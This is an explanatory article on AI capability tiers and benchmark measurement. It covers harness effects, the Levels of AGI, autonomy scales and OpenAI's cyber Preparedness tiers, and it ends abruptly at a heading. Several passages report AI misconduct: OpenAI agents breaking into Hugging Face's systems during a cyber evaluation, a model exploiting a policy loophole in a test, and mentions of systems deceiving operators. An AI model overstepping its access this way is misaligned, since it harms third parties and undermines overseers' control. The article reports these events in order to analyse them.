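# Capability tiers for AI agents, and whether benchmarks such as MMLU and AgentBench show real jumps in capability

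## What tiers, benchmark scores and jumps are

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to complete a task over several steps, acting with tools or inside some environment. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An agent turns part of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, and passes the results back to the model for the next step. People use agents to fix software, research questions on the web and handle customers' refunds.

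Researchers compare agents, and the models inside them, mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while AgentBench tests agents in eight environments and combines the results into one overall score. Developers and researchers also sort systems into tiers, or levels, which are named classes on an ordered scale of capability, autonomy or risk, separated by stated thresholds. Company announcements and press reports often present a higher score or a new tier as a jump in capability, but whether it is one depends on how the score was obtained and on the earlier trend.

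### From capability to tier

A capability is what a system can do under good conditions. People don't observe it directly but infer it from performance, which is what the system did on one occasion. A benchmark score summarizes performance on many occasions as a number, and a tier is a label people give a system because its scores passed a threshold. The inference can go wrong at any of these steps.

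A score can fail to reflect how well a model performed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example involving Opus 4.5, one of the company's Claude models. In a test problem about booking a flight, the model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but it failed under the scoring rule.

Scores also depend on luck, because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose it succeeds on three attempts out of four, and the attempts are independent. If the testers allow three tries and count a success when any of them works (a measure called pass@3), the agent scores about 98%. If all three must work (pass^3), it scores about 42%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a comparison that mixes them could show a large improvement where there was none.

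Inferring a capability from a score is harder. Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results "as if they are synonymous with general model capabilities". But a user wants to know whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics test. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits like personality, and they use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models and breaks it into parts that one can check: whether the test looks like a test of that ability, whether its results predict performance in real settings, and whether they rise and fall with results on tests of similar abilities, and only with those.

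Contamination is a common reason for failing such checks. If test questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. Wrong answer keys also distort scores. Kearns cites work in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems shifted results drastically.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it can no longer distinguish between them. The ceiling can be well below 100%. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws permit such an attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks. A score of 60% is therefore close to the ceiling, though it would look middling to a reader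 who did not know this.

### What the harness contributes

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI uses the word for "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic uses it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat agenthood as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The lack of an agreed definition matters for testing because a program that calls one tool and a program that pursues a goal for hours may both be called agents and need quite different tests.

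The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to the task. It assembles the model's input at each step, carries out the model's tool calls, handles errors, shortens the record of earlier steps when it grows too long, and stops the run at a set limit of steps or cost. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

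Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's score comes from its harness, the software around the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. With the standard harness, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another, so changing the harness for one model made about twice as much difference as changing the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when models are of similar strength.

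That conclusion is probably too general. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an experiment that ran each of three models in each of three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation between solved and failed attempts, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues had written that their thesis would fail if such an experiment, on long tasks and with comparable models, found more variance from models than from harnesses. Here the model's share was nine times the harness's. The harness did affect how much text the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used twice as much per solved task in one harness as in another.

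*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) helps reconcile the two findings. It measured how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models. The agreement coefficient was 0.85 on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain (the interval runs from near zero to 0.58). The choice of harness therefore matters much more on some tests than on others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that a harness can also hide real differences, because models of unequal ability tie when the software performs every critical step itself. A higher score for a newer model is therefore evidence about the model only if the testers kept the harness fixed or tried several.

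### Three meanings of "jump"

A jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Every claim of a jump therefore depends on a trend, even when nobody mentions it, and that trend can be any one of three.

Some claims about jumps concern the size of models or the computing power used to train them. Researchers plot the scores of models from small to large, and a jump with scale is a larger model scoring far above the curve that runs through the smaller ones. That curve is the baseline, and saying that the large model "suddenly" succeeds is meaningless without it. Release dates don't matter here, since the whole family of models may have come out on the same day.

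Other claims are about jumps over time, where the baseline is the record of the best systems over the preceding months or years. A jump over time need not be a jump with scale. If a developer spends ten times the usual amount on training, its model may perform far above the trend over time but exactly as well as expected for its size. Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on whose earlier models form the baseline. A company that has lagged behind its rivals can release a model that is much better than its previous ones but only matches the industry trend.

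A tier label changes in a single step, no matter how much the system itself changed, because the scale has no places between tiers. If a tier begins at a score of 60, a system that moves from 59 to 61 gets a new label, while one that moves from 61 to 79 keeps its old one. A usable baseline for judging the change is the date on which the earlier trend would have reached the threshold. If the system crossed the threshold on about that date, the new label reflects ordinary progress.

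The natural way to measure a jump over time, or a tier based on a measurable score, is by how early the result came. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in the history of technology, measures them this way, in years. In its example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and has now reached 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the advance came 95 years early. AI moves fast enough that months are a better unit. If the best systems have been gaining 15 units a year and a new one arrives four months after the last with a gain of 10, it has made eight months' progress in four and is four months ahead of trend.

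The main advantage of measuring jumps in months is that months can be compared across benchmarks, while points can't. The result still depends on the earlier rate of progress. If that rate had been 10 units a year, the same model would be eight months ahead. The assumed shape of the curve can matter even more. AI Impacts looked at the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 and found eleven advances of ten to a hundred years, assuming linear or exponential growth. A hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one, fits the same record with no advance of more than ten years. Some disagreements about jumps are about which curve to assume, and more data on the new system would not settle them. Estimates of a jump therefore need a margin of error. Epoch AI, for example, put one model about seven months ahead of trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90%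 interval of three to thirteen months.

The unit gives no meaningful figure when the earlier record is flat at zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in existence went from zero to one, which by this measure is infinitely many years of progress. New benchmarks on which every earlier system scored zero pose the same problem, although those systems may still have had some of the ability being tested.

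### How steady progress produces a sudden score

Much of the confusion about jumps comes from the relation between ability and score, which is not a straight line. The usual way to describe it is a logistic curve, taken from the theory of educational testing:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task, between 0 and 1. θ (theta) is the system's latent ability, an unobserved quantity that researchers estimate from many scores. The task's difficulty is d, on the same scale as θ, and a is the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, so that p becomes the average score. The steepness then reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability can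 take a system from failing most of them to passing most of them, and the curve is steep.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Two tests both have a difficulty of 150, but test A has a steepness of 0.3 and test B has a steepness of 0.6. Ability starts at 135 and rises steadily by 15 units a year.

| Month | Ability (θ) | Score on test A (a = 0.3) | Score on test B (a = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
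| 0 | 135 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 140 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 145 | 18% | 4.7% |
| 12 | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 155 | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 160 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 24 | 165 | 98.9% | 99.99% |

Ability grew by the same five units in every row, but the score on test B barely changed for eight months, rose from 5% to 95% over the next eight, and then barely changed again.

Solved for ability, the formula is θ = d + ln(p/(1 − p))/a. A score of 90% requires an ability ln 9/a, or about 2.197/a, above the difficulty d, and a score of 10% corresponds to an ability the same distance below it. Rising from 10% to 90% therefore takes a gain of 4.39/a units. If ability grows by 15 units a year, this takes just under 12 months on test A (14.6 units) and just under 6 months on test B (7.3 units). Ability grows at the same rate in both cases, so the difference in how fast scores rise comes from the tests.

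The same formula explains the periods when scores barely change. The score gained per unit of ability is a × p × (1 − p), which is largest when the score is 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%. On test B, one unit of ability adds about 15 percentage points in the middle but only about 0.6 when the score is 1%. On a test of a hundred tasks, the first four months of progress in the table would most likely not add a single solved task. Ho and colleagues also note that on real tests, guessing alone earns 25% if the questions are multiple-choice with four options, and faulty questions can hold the top score below 100%.

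Running the formula backwards, to estimate ability from scores, removes much of the distortion. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated ability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time, although the fit used no dates. Around April 2024, progress sped up to 1.95 times its former rate. This is an acceleration rather than a jump, because the rate can change without any single model being far above the trend. The acceleration is somewhat uncertain, since the same method wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

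The units of such a scale are arbitrary, because multiplying every ability and difficulty by some number and dividing every steepness by the same number leaves the predicted scores unchanged. A gain of "ten units" therefore means nothing on its own. Dividing the gain by the yearly rate of improvement on the same scale cancels the arbitrary factor and gives a length of time, which is another reason to state jumps in months.

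All this assumes that one number describes a system's ability. Ho and colleagues say that it does not, but keep the assumption because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well. The assumption fails where developers specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. Kearns also found that the one dominant factor behind scores on a large public leaderboard appeared to be a stand-in for model size, so a statistic that looks like general intelligence may partly reflect how big the models are.

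The assumption would fail completely if systems gained one skill without the others and no single ranking held across tests. Contamination or a better harness can produce a similar pattern on a small scale by raising the score on one benchmark but not the others. A logistic model fitted to that benchmark alone would convert the gain into months of progress, like any other gain. Comparing scores on unrelated tests, run under the same conditions, can show whether the gain is limited to one benchmark.

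## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and the levels of autonomy for agents

Many recent tier schemes for AI respond to one from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define six levels on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They first published the scheme in 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

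The levels combine performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general version, for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The examples below come from Morris and colleagues.

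| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none yet |
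| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level if it performs at least that well on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent standard but were only Emerging in mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, which put them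 at Level 1. The 2025 revision kept this placement with its original date, so it doesn't show where current models rank.

Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept its threshold at the 99th percentile. The new label also applies to AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go.

### What a test of the levels would need

The placements are estimates, because Morris and colleagues do not offer a test, though they describe what one would need. It should cover a broad set of abilities, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity, as well as metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even where this makes them hard to score automatically. Since nobody can list every task a general system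 might do, the test would have to keep growing, with an agreed procedure for adding tasks.

Morris and colleagues leave two important questions open. The first is whether the people in the comparison may use tools. They suggest that this depends on the task. A self-driving car, for example, is usefully compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the alternative on the road. The second is what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. This fits poorly with the word "most" in the definition of the levels, which a reader would naturally take to mean more than half.

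Morris and colleagues add that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system which learns how to acquire new skills may reach the next level faster, but they give no data for this conjecture. A simpler reason to expect uneven timing is that the thresholds are not evenly spaced. Suppose that skill at some task follows a normal distribution. The 90th percentile lies about 1.3 standard deviations above the 50th, and the 99th lies about 1.0 above the 90th. If a million adults have the skill, the best of them will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the 99th percentile. A system that improved steadily by one standard deviation a year would take about 15 months to go from Competent to Expert, another 13 to reach Exceptional and another 30 to become Superhuman.

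### From 49% to 51% of tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cognitive tasks and "most" means more than half. A general system meets the Competent standard on 490 of them, and after an update it meets the standard on 510. Its label changes from Emerging AGI to Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best matches most earlier ideas of AGI and may bring rapid social change. Yet the system has improved on only 20 tasks, and because each task also has a threshold, even those gains may be tiny. The system may have outperformed 49% of skilled adults on each of the 20 tasks before the update and 51% after it.

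If the share of tasks the system performed at the Competent standard had been growing by one percentage point a month, the update represents two months of ordinary progress. A later rise to 890 tasks would not change the label unless the system also reached the Expert standard on most tasks.

The test also could not establish which side of the line the system was on, before or after the update. If the 1,000 tasks are a random sample of all the cognitive tasks that matter, the margin of error on a share near one half is about three percentage points either way. Requiring 90% instead shrinks the margin to about two points, but that is still too wide to place a system that moves from 89% to 91%.

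Morris and colleagues recommend that a model's documentation list the levels it reaches on different kinds of task, so that people don't rely on the label alone. The list, rather than the label, would show a reader that little had changed between 490 and 510.

### Which tasks, and which people

The definition of the levels does not favour any particular mix of tasks, so a system's label can also change with the benchmark's mix, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system reaches the Competent standard on 90% of writing and programming tasks and on 20% of everything else. If writing and programming make up 40% of the benchmark, the system is Competent on 48% of the tasks and counts as Emerging. If they make up half, it is Competent on 55% and counts as Competent AGI. It reaches the 50% threshold when writing and programming make up about 43% of the benchmark.

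The comparison group matters at least as much. Morris and colleagues apparently depart from their own rule when they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw. The rule calls for a comparison with people who have the skill, and beating most people is much easier than beating 90% of competent illustrators. They also note that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, since most users do not know how to write the prompts that produce its best images.

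*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, proposes comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, instead of with skilled adults. Three of the people behind the 2023 levels, including Morris, also worked on this framework. The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's rating. Suppose that one adult in ten can translate Japanese, and that a system outperforms 20% of those translators. It falls well short of Competent when compared with skilled adults, but would count as Expert when compared with all adults, because it beats the 90% who cannot translate Japanese and a fifth of the rest, or 92% in total. The difference should usually be smaller for the abilities that Burnell and colleagues want to test, such as memory and attention, because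 nearly everybody has them to some degree.

Aguilera Briones (2026) generalises the point in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort, and these choices largely determine whether a system qualifies. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a ladder of capabilities, on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and those based on economic value were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions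 and did the scoring alone, so other raters might sort them differently, but it is hard to dispute that widely used definitions disagree about the same systems.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Morris and colleagues rate a system's capability separately from its autonomy, which is how much people let it do by itself. Their autonomy scale runs from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where AI is a fully autonomous agent. At Levels 1 to 4, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, respectively. Greater capability makes greater autonomy possible, but people may still prefer less. For example, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are widely available.

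*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper gives one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, the same request at every level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

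| Level and user's role | What happens with the request | Systems placed there, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| L1: operator | The user plans the research and does the searching. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2: collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. | OpenAI's Operator |
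| L3: consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but cannot take over. | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4: approver | The agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. The user supplies passwords and confirms the format of the report. | Devin, Manus, SWE-agent |
| L5: observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

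A developer could take the agent in this example from L2 to L4 in an afternoon by removing the points at which it stops for the user, without making it any more capable. A company can also install a much stronger model and keep the agent at L2 because its customers want to stay involved.

The level numbers also mean different things on the two autonomy scales. Morris and colleagues list their Level 5 as not yet unlocked and expect it to require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, because they assume that a fully autonomous agent acts in line with human wishes and knows when to consult people. Feng and colleagues don't make that assumption, and they place two existing systems at L5, including Voyager, a 2023 program that plays Minecraft. An announcement that an agent has "Level 5 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

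Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy through an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. If an agent succeeds on 55% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 90% with advice, it is L5 at a threshold of 50%, L4 at 70% and L3 at 85%. Any report of the level therefore needs to include the threshold. The test also partly measures capability, which the definition of the levels excludes, because a stronger model would raise the level even if the developer changed nothing about how the agent deals with its user.

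Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, avoid this by using two scales. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and needed a procedure for approving agents. Assessors first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and this sets an upper limit on what the company may permit it to do, from A1 to A5. The company then picks a permission level according to the risks. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 because it plans and carries out the whole job from a general instruction. The company runs it at A3, under human supervision, because a faulty repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a sizing mistake can't be undone once the equipment is down a well. If the company gains confidence in an agent that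 has not itself changed, it can raise the permission level and leave the capability rating as it was.

### Profiles instead of one level

The most familiar model for all these scales is the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation. Morris and colleagues cite it as a precedent for clear policy discussion, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt their autonomy scale from it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At Level 2, the car combines several automated functions while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3, it drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, it needs no human intervention under specified conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none under any conditions.

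The levels of driving automation divide the work between car and driver and do not rank driving skill. A taxi that drives itself in one sunny city can be at Level 4, while a car that copes with far more kinds of road stays at Level 3 because someone must be ready to take the wheel. The scale works reasonably well because all the vehicles do the same job. An agent may both write code and answer customers, and a single level can't show that these jobs need different supervision.

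Kasirzadeh and Gabriel respond by giving each agent a profile on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings, and how consequential those are), goal complexity and generality. They object in particular to treating generality as something a system either has or lacks, and use six steps for it, from no ability in any domain to the full range of human cognitive tasks. The criticism applies better to the two columns in the table of Morris and colleagues than to their text, which already describes generality as a range. These are the four profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up:

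| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo's car ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on three scales and below it on the fourth, so neither can be called more advanced overall. The profiles also show where systems differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale except generality, partly because it has tools, which raise efficacy for any model that uses them. A single label would not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

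Profiles do not remove the thresholds. The fourth step on the generality scale requires an agent to operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains, which recreates the 49% problem on one of the four axes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also assigned the steps by judgement, without a test that others could repeat.

Numeric thresholds alone would not solve this, because whether an agent passes can depend on the target testers choose. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) scores agents from 0 to 1 on ten axes and sets minimum scores for each level. For example, an agent needs 0.7 on planning to reach the level nicknamed "Baby AGI". Testers convert a raw result r into a score using (r − L)/(U − L), where L is the result of a strong existing system and U is a target, such as the performance of an expert team. If an agent's raw planning result is 0.60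 and L is 0.20, it scores 0.67 and fails when testers set U at 0.80, but scores 0.73 and passes when they set U at 0.75.

The overall index in this scheme can itself create a jump. Chojecki combines the ten scores in a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero, which is meant to penalise lopsided systems. If an agent scores 0.8 on nine axes and its memory score rises from 0 to 0.01, its index rises from 0 to about 0.52 with the default weights. The agent's level does not change, because the gates require far more than 0.01 for memory, but a chart of the index would show a large jump.

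Other recent frameworks do not assign an overall level. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published AI Capability Indicators in 2025 that rate AI on nine separate five-level scales, for abilities such as language, problem solving and social interaction. Burnell and colleagues drop numbered steps. They divide cognition into ten faculties and would report, for each, the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty, so a rise from 49% to 51% would appear as two points. This is still a plan, and their published profiles describe hypothetical systems. They also find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

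### When a threshold is useful

Levels help people understand what others mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues compare nine existing definitions of AGI and show where some of them would fall on their scale. Two researchers who held that AGI had already arrived in 2023 meant something close to Emerging AGI. OpenAI's definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI exists may agree about what the systems can do and only define the term differently.

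The levels can also help people plan for risks. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses to become a concern around Expert AGI, and the most extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators, around Exceptional AGI and beyond. They expect some risks to shrink at higher levels, since more capable systems make fewer mistakes.

The best argument for thresholds is that rules need them. The law limits the alcohol in a driver's blood, although nobody believes that driving ability collapses at that exact figure, and OpenAI and Anthropic attach safeguards to their own capability tiers. A threshold can serve this purpose even if a system barely changes as it crosses the line, as long as people know in advance where the line is and can measure which systems have crossed it. The Levels of AGI do not yet meet that condition. A law that referred to "Competent AGI" would let whoever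 chose the tasks, the required share of tasks and the comparison group decide which systems qualified.

Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival, which affects company valuations, regulation and public research budgets. A developer that stands to gain from a particular verdict is a poor judge, even if its definition is sound. This conflict of interest seems a stronger objection to levels than their arbitrariness, because an arbitrary line can still be fair if the people who draw it cannot move it after seeing the results.

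At present, most ratings on these scales come from the people who designed them. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023, Feng and colleagues the agents of mid-2025, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel their four examples. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues placed the most advanced AI coding agents at C4 on their own scale, the level for agents that can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal. They gave this as an illustration, without naming products or reporting a test. They treated C5, the level for an agent that could run an entire operation by itself, as a matter of debate, and mentioned that some people may consider the agent software OpenClaw close to it. They plan to study how much such judgements vary between applications.

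## Tiers that trigger safeguards: OpenAI's cyber levels and Anthropic's automation levels

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale for AI: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which act on behalf of their users; innovators, which help to invent things; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI attached no public test to the stages, so people outside the company could not check whether it had reached one. Reaching a stage also didn't oblige OpenAI to do anything.

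OpenAI has promised to add safeguards when a model enters one of its risk tiers, and in the highest tier to stop development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. It has reasons beyond publicity to care which tier a model is in, because placing a model too low leaves people exposed to harm and placing it too high delays a product.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two tiers, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI removed the low and medium tiers of an older version because they had played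 no part in how it ran the framework.

The cyber tiers refer to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A "hardened" system has strong defences.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. | With tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working zero-day exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Alternatively, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. |
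| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before release. Before large-scale use inside the company, add safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. | Apply safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. |

OpenAI uses test scores as evidence of a model's tier, but people make the decision. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a result chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a tier. Human experts can then investigate further. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group considers the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment", and judgment is necessary because the definitions don't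 specify how many systems count as "many" or how hard a target must be to count as hardened.

The testers try to find the most a model can do. They use a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best harness available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to use the model. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but it means the evidence for a tier may come from a different setup than the one customers get.

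*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, praised the framework's clearer structure but expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber. It also objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### From High to Critical in seven months

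Test scores rose sharply before OpenAI changed any cyber tier. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a system breaks into a practice target to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On the two invented tests in the first section, the same rise would mean about six months of progress on test A and three on test B. Without knowing how steep the real test is, we can't tell whether these three months produced a jump. OpenAI did not treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High, but said it would now plan and evaluate as though each new model could be.

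The first change came on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It did this as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model met the definition. The rating meant that OpenAI could no longer be confident the model was safe without extra protection, so it is odd that Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* presented it as an accomplishment and a "pivotal moment". For models in this tier, OpenAI trained refusals into the model, ran classifiers that look for harmful cyber requests, and searched for misuse after the fact.

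Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, the next threshold, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that indicated significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. The announcement contained no scores.

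OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold as of 18 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covered.

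OpenAI took these measures partly because of the tier and partly because its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cyber evaluation. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it's unclear how much it would have done because of the tier alone.

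On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two kinds of evidence, the first from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra took control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

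The second kind of evidence came from experts who had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several previously unknown flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The expert assessments must have counted for more than the benchmarks, because the definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. Astra's result on another benchmark, ExploitGym, was less dramatic. It scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, well short of the 65% that Epoch AI treats as full marks. The published expert evidence describes only one browser and one operating system, while the first part of the definition requires "many" critical systems.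 OpenAI may have tested more than it described. The published evidence makes the designation plausible, but it isn't enough for an outsider to confirm it.

### What the Critical label changed

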